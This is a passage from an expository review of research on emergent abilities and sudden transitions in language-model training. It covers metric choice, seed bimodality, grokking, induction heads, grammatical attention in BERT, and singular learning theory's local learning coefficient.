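Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 language models with between 300 million and 32 billion weights. They plotted test scores against each model's loss on its training text instead of against model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, all exam questions or mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

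They repeated the analysis with smooth scores on the two sets of exam questions. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 0.25. A model that puts 0.7 on an option chosen at random and 0.1 on each of the others averages 1.02. It can improve from 1.02 to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. Some of the smooth improvement in other Brier curves may also come from falling confidence.

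Du and colleagues' result is good evidence that changing the score does not always remove a threshold. But once the loss falls below the threshold of 2.2, the scores climb gradually rather than jump, and nothing in the data suggests two stable levels of performance at the same loss.

An average can also stay flat while its parts move in opposite directions. If accuracy rises from 30 to 40 percent on the easy half of a test and falls from 30 to 20 percent on the hard half, the average stays at 30 percent. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated easy questions from hard ones. As models grew, performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose steadily, while performance on hard questions fell and then rose. The two trends cancelled at first, and the average began to rise sharply when performance on easy questions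 started to improve again.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It says that no one has yet worked out how to tell which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

### Two clusters of outcomes

Most plots of emergent abilities show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models from hundreds of different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of models failing and another largely succeeding. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

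A simple case shows how both can happen. Suppose failed models score 0, successful ones score 90 percent, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. The average score then rises in a straight line from 9 to 81 percent. Someone who trains only one model at each size has a 57 percent chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 90 percent, and will usually see the scores zigzag otherwise. Either way, they couldn't tell from those scores that the chance of success rises steadily with size.

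Zhao and colleagues checked whether the exact-match measure had created the clusters. For each sum, they took the loss on the model's worst token, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities, and averaged it over the test. The clusters remained. Successful runs did seem to appear suddenly as model size increased. They first occurred when the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well before success became the usual outcome. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity the task requires.

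They then tested Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. For each mixture of training data, they made 80 copies with random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer. They continued training these copies on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. With 5 percent exam questions, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion weights scored near zero. With 10 percent, some stayed near zero and others reached 25 percent or more. With over 20 percent, all of them scored around chance or better. The model with 1.5 billion weights consistently scored around chance or better with 10 percent exam questions.

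At 10 percent, the smaller model's loss on the exam was also bimodal. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the nearest one with a single hump, gave p < 0.001. The models' loss on ordinary text had only one hump. But guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so the gap between the clusters mainly separates models that produce a valid answer from models that do not, which is evidence of a sudden difference in following the format rather than in knowledge.

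Models can form two clusters at the end of training without having two resting states. Runs that follow Saxe and colleagues' S-shaped curve from widely different starting values form two clusters if they all stop at the same time. To rule this out, an experimenter could keep training the failed models and see whether they catch up.

An experiment on English grammar provides stronger evidence of separate end states. Models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order, and the test used sentences on which the rules disagree. Three-layer models scored around 70 percent and applied neither rule consistently. Of the six-layer models, trained from 80 random seeds, most scored 100 percent by following the structural rule, and some scored 0 by following the word-order rule. Both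 groups had found a complete solution, so the models that scored 0 were not just slower to generalize.

Detecting clusters among runs takes more repeats than most experiments include. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a case in which 40 percent of runs scored around 0.09 and 60 percent around 0.80. The dip test gave p = 0.38 with five seeds and p = 0.07 with ten, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. With this split, three runs would all fall in the same cluster 28 percent of the time.

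### Random moments in training

Some of the strongest evidence for sudden gains within a single run comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026). The paper studies Pythia, a public family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers.

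The researchers measured the probability of the correct next token, so no cutoff could create a jump. This probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing varied between seeds, and larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. The researchers tested one prompt at a time because models learn different prompts at slightly different moments, and averaging over them would blur the rise.

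The rise coincided with a change in several *attention heads*, the components that determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some attended to the previous token and others to the token that needed copying. Baherwani and colleagues imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model already had nearly everything else the task required.

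The researchers had chosen those 16 heads because changing them helped most on the same prompt, so some improvement was likely. Testing the heads on different prompts would have been more convincing. They also tested the idea during training, on an artificial task in which each of 16 output bits depends on three of 16 input bits. The total loss fell in steps, each corresponding to the network learning one output bit. When they biased the attention heads towards the correct inputs from the start, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

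These experiments link a sudden gain under a smooth measure to a specific change inside the model. They cover simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion weights. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more advanced abilities arise in the same way.

### Fitting first, generalizing later

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several ways to check a claimed jump, including using smoother scores, trying different prompts, reporting results separately for easy and hard questions, and looking for internal measures that change before the jump. The best-known search for such measures concerns *grokking*, which differs from the jumps in Pythia because the network has already fitted its training data when the jump occurs.

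In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small artificial datasets. Some networks fitted their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, then reached perfect performance on the new ones after much more training. This took more training on smaller datasets.

The delay depends partly on how the experimenter sets up the network. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, plotted loss against the overall size of the weights and found that the curve is typically L-shaped for training data and U-shaped for new data. A network with large weights can fit its training data, on the flat part of the L, while it is still far from the bottom of the U. It generalizes only after its weights have shrunk. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking in networks that learned from images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it on the kind of dataset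 where it was first seen.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network computes its answers. The network had learned to add whole numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), its accuracy soon reached 100 percent on the training examples but remained low on new ones.

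The network converts each number into an angle. If one step is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19, then 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3. Together they make 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9, and 117.9 degrees is 37 steps. The remainder of 150 after division by 113 is indeed 37. To add the angles, the network uses identities such as

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

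where a and b are the numbers and w is the angle per step. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. With w at 3.19 degrees, the neighbouring wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network adds the scores for several values of w, which separates the answers better.

Nanda and colleagues identified which values of w the finished network used, then computed two progress measures at earlier checkpoints. For the first, they kept only the rotations by those values in the outputs and computed the loss. For the second, they removed only those rotations and measured how much worse the network did on its training data. Both measures changed during the plateau, before performance on new examples improved. They divide training into memorization, the formation of the rotation circuit, and a cleanup in which the network loses its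 memorized components.

According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), grokking occurs during the cleanup because the memorized solution interferes with the circuit's answers to new problems until then. A smoother score would not have removed the jump here, since the loss on new examples also drops sharply. The jump disappears only when a researcher measures the two competing solutions separately.

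The progress measures are more useful for explaining the jump afterwards than for predicting it, because computing them requires the values of w that the finished network uses. They are also specific to one algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that networks can learn modular addition by other algorithms, or by several in parallel, so measures built for one algorithm may miss progress on another.

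### A transition in the amount of data

Some physicists instead describe grokking as a *first-order* phase transition, like boiling, in which two phases compete and can exist side by side at the critical point. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) derives such a transition theoretically in a network's internal representation of the data. Others have compared grokking to a continuous transition or to the slow relaxation of glass.

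Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed the question experimentally in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. Their control variable is the fraction f of all possible sums that the network sees in training. The system size is the modulus p, a prime number, which they varied while keeping the network's architecture fixed. In the main experiment, they trained networks with 50 random seeds for each combination of 13 primes and ten fractions.

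They measured how concentrated the network's internal activity is. On examples kept out of training, they found the directions in which the activity varies most, and computed

m = ln(share of the variance in the top five directions / share in all the others).

If the top five directions hold half the variance, m is 0, and if they hold 90 percent, m is about 2.2. As f increased, m rose, more steeply for larger primes.

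To look for a common critical point, Bi and colleagues used 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²), where the brackets are averages over seeds. Near a true transition, curves of this quantity for different sizes should cross at the same value of f. The curves crossed near 0.39, and near 0.42 in a second experiment with larger primes and more closely spaced fractions. The researchers also compared two formulas for how the largest spread between seeds changes with p. The spread should keep growing with size in a transition but level off in a smooth change. Continued growth fitted better, by 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, which like the BIC penalizes extra parameters.

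That advantage comes from only six primes and one formula for levelling off, so it is less decisive than it looks. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test every smooth alternative. They did specify which results would have counted against a transition, as the critics of catastrophe theory had asked modellers to do.

The evidence for a *first-order* transition is weaker. The crossing quantity became negative for the two largest primes, as it can in such a transition. But if two phases coexisted at the critical fraction, some seeds should end in each phase and the distribution of m should have two peaks, and it had only one. Bi and colleagues leave the type of transition unresolved. A hysteresis test would help. An experimenter could take a network that has already generalized, keep training it on fewer and fewer examples, and check whether it still generalizes at fractions too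 small for a fresh network to learn to generalize.

Nanda and colleagues' account of gradual change is compatible with a transition of this sort, because Bi and colleagues compare where networks end up at different values of f, not how one network changes over time. The two-weight network also has a bifurcation as weight decay varies between runs, but its weights change smoothly during any single run.

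### Gains hidden in a smooth loss

Nanda and colleagues also speculated that phase transitions are everywhere in training but are hidden in the total loss. If a network learns 100 skills, each suddenly and at a different time, the total loss falls in 100 small steps that look like a smooth decline. Similarly, if children's scores jump at different ages, averaging the scores hides the jumps.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such steps without deciding in advance which skills to test. Their method, POLCA, divides each change in the loss in two ways. It separates the examples from one another, and it splits the movement of the weights into directions, chosen for the high curvature of the loss along them. For each direction, the contribution to the change in an example's loss is approximately

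(slope of that example's loss in the direction) × (distance the weights moved in the direction),

plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these contributions over time gives a separate curve for each example and direction. A clustering program then groups the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

The researchers tried this on a small network that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1 to the next column. In the best cluster, only 51 percent of the digits required a carry. With POLCA, the best cluster reached 97 percent. POLCA had more chances to produce a good cluster, because it clusters the examples again for each direction, but one of the two leading directions alone gave a cluster with 90 percent. Since POLCA had no information about carrying, this is good evidence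 that it found a real skill. In a language model with 40 million weights, the clusters often matched grammatical patterns, such as nouns that rename the noun before them.

The evidence that the network learned these skills suddenly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues report hidden breakthroughs in 35.5 percent of POLCA's clusters and in none of the clusters based on ordinary loss. They define a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and count it as hidden if, on average, it comes after the total loss has flattened. But every curve has such a point, even a straight line with a little noise, so the definition also needs a minimum size for the acceleration.

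Splitting the movement into directions can even create a step. If someone walks down a uniform slope at constant speed, first east and then north, their height falls steadily, but the descent due to walking north is zero for the first half of the walk and then suddenly begins. A network's weights can likewise change direction while the network improves steadily on every example.

A measure can therefore hide a jump as well as create the appearance of one, and a smoother or more detailed measure does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the network more accurately. An experimenter could test the carrying skill by moving the weights back along the relevant direction to where they were before the step. If the network then failed at sums with a carry but still solved the others, the step would mark a real change in what the network can do.

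## Induction heads and syntax: interfering with training to test a transition

Moving a trained network's weights back along one direction can show what the network relies on now, but not whether one change during training caused another. To test that, researchers have to prevent or alter the first change and see whether the second still happens. They have done this for two well-known transitions in language models. In one, attention heads that copy repeated text appear at the same time as the model gets better at using context in general. In the other, attention heads that link grammatically related words appear shortly before the model gets better at grammar.

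### Copying from earlier in the text

An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example A B C A B, where the likely next token is C. The prediction requires two heads in different layers. The first, called a *previous-token head*, adds a record of the preceding token to each token.

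| Position | Token | Record added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | follows A |
| 3 | C | follows B |
| 4 | A | follows C |
| 5 | B | follows A |

The induction head then uses these records. At position 5 the current token is B, so the head attends to position 3, which has the record "follows B." It retrieves the token there, C, and raises the probability that C comes next. The rule works for any tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training.

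A standard model needs two layers for this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the second B and the token it has to retrieve share no information at first. To detect induction heads, researchers show a model a random sequence twice and measure how much attention each head gives to the correct earlier position. This measure, the *prefix-matching score*, runs from 0 to 1.

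### A bump in the loss

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

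Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window, and the total loss curve showed a bump where the loss briefly fell faster. An ordinary one-layer model had no bump and no induction heads, and its in-context learning never improved much. Olsson and colleagues call the event a phase change and compare it to melting ice. The curves support that term only in its loosest sense, a fast change in some score.

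After the change, the models were much better at predicting the end of the recurring name "Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. But they became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of Mrs Potter, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. A copying rule would explain this new error, but a general gain in skill would not.

### Six lines of evidence

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads perform most in-context learning in models of any size. They offered six lines of evidence and graded each one separately for three groups of models. The small models have one to six layers, some with attention alone and some with MLPs, which are layers that process each token separately. The large models have 13 million to 13 billion weights. These are the grades for the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning:

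| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
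| Some induction heads also perform abstract tasks | None | None | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism ought to help | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Large models' curves resemble small models' | None | None | Analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades some of its evidence higher for the weaker claim that induction heads contribute *something* to in-context learning. For that claim, it rates the argument from the mechanism as strong for small models and medium for large ones. Its overall grade for large models is still no better than medium, and the evidence is mostly correlational.

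The architectural experiment was an early intervention in training. Attention compares a *query*, computed from the current token, with a *key* computed from each earlier token. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend neighbouring keys:

new key = s × (token's own key) + (1 − s) × (previous token's key),

where training sets s between 0 and 1. A single layer can then find the token that followed an earlier B. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. This counts against one rival explanation, that the jump marks a general ability to combine layers, since a one-layer model has no layers to combine. But the experiment covered only one- and two-layer models.

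The removal experiments switched off heads in finished or partly trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no such results for their large models, but they found heads in the 13-billion-weight model that copied random sequences and also did something more abstract. One matched words between English, French and German. Another sorted phrases such as "blue pear" and "March snake" by type, and gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier examples of the correct type.

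Later removal experiments had mixed results. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on an artificial task, while a model with 3 billion weights stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports removing only the strongest induction head from small public models. The loss of in-context copying was significant in three models but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP from the same layer did at least as much damage.

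### What coinciding curves leave open

Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that when two curves rise together, one change may have caused the other, or a third may have caused both. They also saved the large models only about 15 times, at step counts that doubled each time. The transition window spans one doubling, so it contains only about one checkpoint, and events that seem simultaneous could be more than a billion tokens apart. In the small models, the change came between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, which overlaps with a scheduled increase in learning rate that ended at 1.5 billion.

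The two measurements are also less independent than they look. Ordinary text contains many repeated phrases, and there is more earlier text to repeat at the 500th token than at the 50th. A score based on those positions therefore rises when a model learns to copy, whether or not it has learned anything else from context. Olsson and colleagues found it strange that a two-layer model and one with 13 billion weights reached nearly the same score. The larger model gains most of its advantage in the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out.

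### Fixing parts of the circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied why the drop in loss is sudden. They trained a two-layer attention-only model on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained images of two different characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the images. The model had to give the label that had followed that image. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorizing them didn't help. The model first learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50 percent accuracy. After a plateau, the loss fell suddenly and accuracy reached 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

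The researchers then repeated the training with chosen activations (the numbers passed between parts of the network) held at ideal values from the first step. They called this *clamping*. To keep the experiment simple, they left only one second-layer head active.

| Held fixed throughout training | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
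| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | The rest | Similar plateau and drop |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Much sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Small plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |

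"What needs to go right for an induction head?" concludes that three sub-circuits have to develop together. One passes information about the previous token forward, one matches the current token to that information, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the first two and assumed that copying was easy.

A simplified version of their toy model shows why the combination produces a plateau. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts and let the loss be ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at the rate

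da/dt = bc(1 − abc).

If all three start at 0.1, a initially grows at a rate of about 0.01. Holding c at 1 raises that initial rate to about 0.1, and holding both b and c at 1 raises it to 0.9, after which it declines smoothly. As in Saxe and colleagues' deep linear networks, the plateau comes from a saddle point of a fixed loss function.

The researchers also used the clamps to explain why adding character classes or labels delayed the drop. When they trained the parts separately, more classes slowed only matching, and more labels slowed only copying. Progress measures taken from ordinary training could not separate the parts as clearly, because copying and the larger circuit both seemed to improve suddenly.

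These results show that a part can be necessary without marking a developmental stage. The network cannot answer without copying, but copying improves smoothly when the other parts are already in place, so the sudden drop comes from learning the parts together.

Clamping can also make the task easier. Singh and colleagues note that fixing the previous-token step separated two kinds of information that the network normally has to disentangle. Their copying clamp also ruled out the three labels that were not in the sequence. Guessing between the remaining two labels gives a loss of 0.69, compared with about 1.61 for guessing among all five. Part of the faster learning is therefore due to the easier task.

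The experiment also shows a weakness of removing heads after training. Removing the strongest induction head from a finished eight-head model reduced accuracy by only about 1 percentage point because the other heads made up for its absence, yet that head alone could reach 98 percent accuracy. Each of the eight could learn the task when trained as the only second-layer head, though more slowly than all eight together.

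### Attention to grammar before grammatical ability

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, changed the training objective. They studied BERT, a masked language model that learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as that between an adjective and its noun. The researchers measured this specialization by how often the best head for each relation picked out the word that a grammatical analysis links to the current word.

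In three runs with different seeds, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Grammatical attention rose abruptly at the start of the drop and then levelled off. Later in the same drop, the models began to improve on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a correct sentence such as "These patients do respect themselves" to one ending in "himself". Both changes were still abrupt when measured with continuous scores, so a scoring cutoff did not create them.

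Seeing one change before the other does not show that the second depends on the first. Among 25 fully trained BERT models with different seeds, those with more grammatical attention did not have better grammar or a lower loss. The second change could still depend on the first if a model needs only a certain amount of grammatical attention and all 25 had enough, since the remaining differences would then not matter.

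To test dependence, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words).

A positive λ suppresses this attention and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. Guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP.

| Grammatical attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
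|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing grammatical attention removed both the rise in that attention and the sudden improvement in grammar. This showed that the improvement depended on the attention, which the matching timing of the two changes could not have shown. Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical attention is necessary for complex grammar, but this is too strong as a general statement, because the suppressed models kept about 70 percent of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing. Encouraging the attention did not raise the grammar score and made the loss much worse.

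Suppressing grammatical attention for only 3,000 steps made its subsequent rise earlier and larger, and slightly lowered the loss at 100,000 steps. That advantage was no longer significant after further training. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the rise, and eventually prevented it. While grammatical attention was suppressed, the models began another improvement at about 6,000 steps, which the researchers attribute to an alternative strategy based on more distant words. Ending the suppression during that improvement produced the worst models on every measure.

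Once the added term is gone, all the models train on the same loss function, so their different outcomes depend on their history. This resembles hysteresis, with λ as the control variable. Establishing hysteresis would require showing that the models had settled, because a model that is merely late could still catch up. There is some evidence that the difference lasts. Even after long training, models with 3,000 steps of suppression differed more in their predictions from ordinary models than ordinary models differed from one another.

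It is harder to know what the added term suppressed. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and Chen and colleagues found that the suppressed models no longer gave most of their attention to the nearest words. The loss of grammatical ability could therefore come partly from poorer use of nearby text. An informative control would penalize attention between equally close words with no grammatical link. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their term may affect something related to grammatical attention. In the term's favour, they observe that whenever they changed when this attention rose, grammar still improved afterwards.

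### Taking away the reward for copying

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of test to Olsson and colleagues' larger claim. They trained two models with a billion weights each. For one, they left out of the loss every token that the model could predict by copying what had followed an earlier occurrence of the preceding token, which excluded 31.7 percent of the tokens.

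After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued 93.7 percent of random repeated sequences correctly, and the altered model 13.3 percent. A control model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5 percent. The altered model's copying later improved somewhat, but at the end of training it was still 66 percent less accurate than the ordinary model's.

The altered model could still learn other tasks from examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", for instance, a model has to answer "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt. On 34 such tasks, the altered model averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary model 20.6 percent. When none of the examples contained the correct answer, the altered model scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary model 15.1 percent. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time.

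The sudden rise in Olsson and colleagues' score disappeared in the altered model. It also disappeared in the ordinary model when Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only from tokens that copying could not predict. The original transition was therefore mainly a transition in copying, which is a real change in the model but not the start of in-context learning in general.

This intervention also changed the task. Wherever the next token still counted in training, the correct one had never followed the current token before, so training rewarded the altered model for avoiding repeats. This tendency would help when the correct answer is missing from the examples, and may explain part of the altered model's lead in those cases. The altered model also still had some weak induction heads, so the experiment does not prove that other kinds of in-context learning can work without them. The main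 results come from one seed per condition, with two supplementary runs.

Other experiments have separated induction heads from the abilities they seem to support. Sabry and Belz's *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) added short repeated sequences to the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion weights. This strengthened induction heads but did not consistently improve learning from examples. Removing the strongest induction heads harmed models trained only on natural text the most, so the extra heads were active but not essential. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion weights a built-in copying component. These models copied better than ordinary ones but formed fewer induction heads (4, compared with 13 to 15, on a test with 128-token sequences).

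Induction heads may matter less for learning tasks from examples than *function vector heads*, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. Şahin and colleagues cite *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) for this finding. They also cite correlational evidence that some function vector heads begin as induction heads. If induction heads usually turn into function vector heads, they could still help an ordinary model, even though the altered model performed the tasks with fewer induction heads.

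### Seeds, data and model size

Olsson and colleagues trained each of their models once. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, repeated six training configurations with three seeds each and found that the heads formed at nearly the same time in each repeat. Across all their configurations, the number of training steps before the heads appeared was approximately

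e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps for a batch of 16 and 780 for a batch of 512. Those correspond to about 46 million and 410 million tokens. A window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is therefore a feature of one training setup and not a fixed age at which language models change.

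Model size had no significant effect between 50 million and 7 billion weights. Baherwani and colleagues, however, found that larger Pythia models learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers earlier on average, and that the timing varied between seeds. The two results may be compatible, since a model could form its first induction head at a predictable time but only later apply it to a particular prompt.

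Whether induction heads form depends on the training data. They did not form within a billion tokens of training when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer. In artificial text, they formed only if pairs of tokens recurred often enough and reliably enough. Reliability mattered more than frequency. When a token reappeared, the token that had followed it before had to be likely enough to follow it again for copying to improve predictions.

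This boundary might mark a bifurcation, with the reliability of repeats as the control variable. Aoyama and colleagues trained a separate network for each setting, so their experiment could not detect hysteresis. A test like the one suggested earlier for grokking could detect it by gradually making the repeats less reliable after the heads had formed.

The apparent order of events within a run depends partly on the measure. Aoyama and colleagues found that attention to the correct earlier token always rose before accuracy in predicting the next token. But accuracy counts only the model's top choice, so it stays the same if the correct token moves from 50,257th place to second. The average rank of the correct token improved at about the same time as the attention, so the delay in accuracy is weak evidence that the heads came first.

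In-context learning can also disappear again. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a model in which a hybrid strategy, combining context with information stored in the weights, eventually replaced in-context learning. The two strategies compete but share sub-circuits. In this model, in-context learning could not emerge quickly by itself and depended on the slow development of the hybrid strategy. The order in which two abilities peak therefore does not show which one helped the other develop.

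## Stages read from the geometry of the loss

The experiments on induction heads and grammar started from abilities that researchers already knew how to measure. In *developmental interpretability*, a research programme that began in 2023, researchers look for stages in training without deciding beforehand what the network is learning. The programme grew out of a meeting between AI safety researchers and specialists in *singular learning theory*. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for statistical models in which many settings of the weights produce the same outputs.

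The safety motive is that regular tests can show where a network's behaviour is heading while it changes slowly, but give no warning of a dangerous ability that forms suddenly. The programme's founders hoped to detect sudden changes during training, so that developers would know when to examine a network closely and perhaps halt the run. They acknowledged a debt to Thom's book, though they called his programme controversial. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, then asked whether neural network training has a counterpart to Waddington's hillside.

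### Measuring degeneracy by volume

The programme's main instrument is the *local learning coefficient*, or LLC. Start at a minimum of the loss and take all the nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above it. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V of this set, and for small ε

V ≈ constant × ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC. The table shows what a single weight w, measured from the minimum, contributes to it.

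| How the loss depends on w | Width of the low-loss range | Width after ε falls 10,000-fold | Contribution to the LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 100 times narrower | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 10 times narrower | 1/4 |
| Not at all | Fixed | Unchanged | 0 |

If the loss is a sum of such terms, their contributions to the LLC add, so a network with d ordinary quadratic directions has an LLC of d/2. A lower LLC means more degeneracy. It does not mean less curvature, because the ranges for 100w² and w² differ in width but shrink at the same rate.

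The two-weight network with weight decay shows how the LLC behaves at a bifurcation. When the penalty γ is above 1, the minimum at zero is quadratic in both directions and the LLC is 1. At γ = 1 the loss near zero is

½ + (u − v)²/2 + u²v²/2,

which is quadratic across the line u = v but quartic along it, so the LLC is 3/4. For γ between 0 and 1 it is 1 again, at each of the two new minima. The LLC therefore dips at the moment when one resting state splits into two.

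### How more data change the favoured region

Watanabe's theory connects the LLC with Bayesian inference. The *free energy* F of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of its probability, leaving out a factor that all regions share, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For a large number of examples n,

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c,

where L is the lowest loss in the region and c collects the smaller terms. The first term arises because each example multiplies the probability of the best weights by e^(−L) on average. Weights whose loss is much more than 1/n higher contribute almost nothing. The remaining weights fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that volume is λ log n.

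Suppose a simple region again has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex region's, and the complex region's LLC is 2 higher. If the constants are equal, the two free energies match when 0.01n = 2 log n, at n = 1,457. The smaller terms also matter, because if c is 3 higher in the complex region, the free energies match at n = 1,799 instead.

The formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data, but a shift from one region to another happens at some finite sample size n. Only an experiment can show whether that n is large enough for the formula to hold approximately.

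### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, ran such an experiment. (Zhongtian Chen led this study, and a different Chen led the one on grammar in BERT.) Their network receives six numbers, only one of which is above zero, compresses them into two, and tries to rebuild the original six:

output = max(0, WᵀWx + b).

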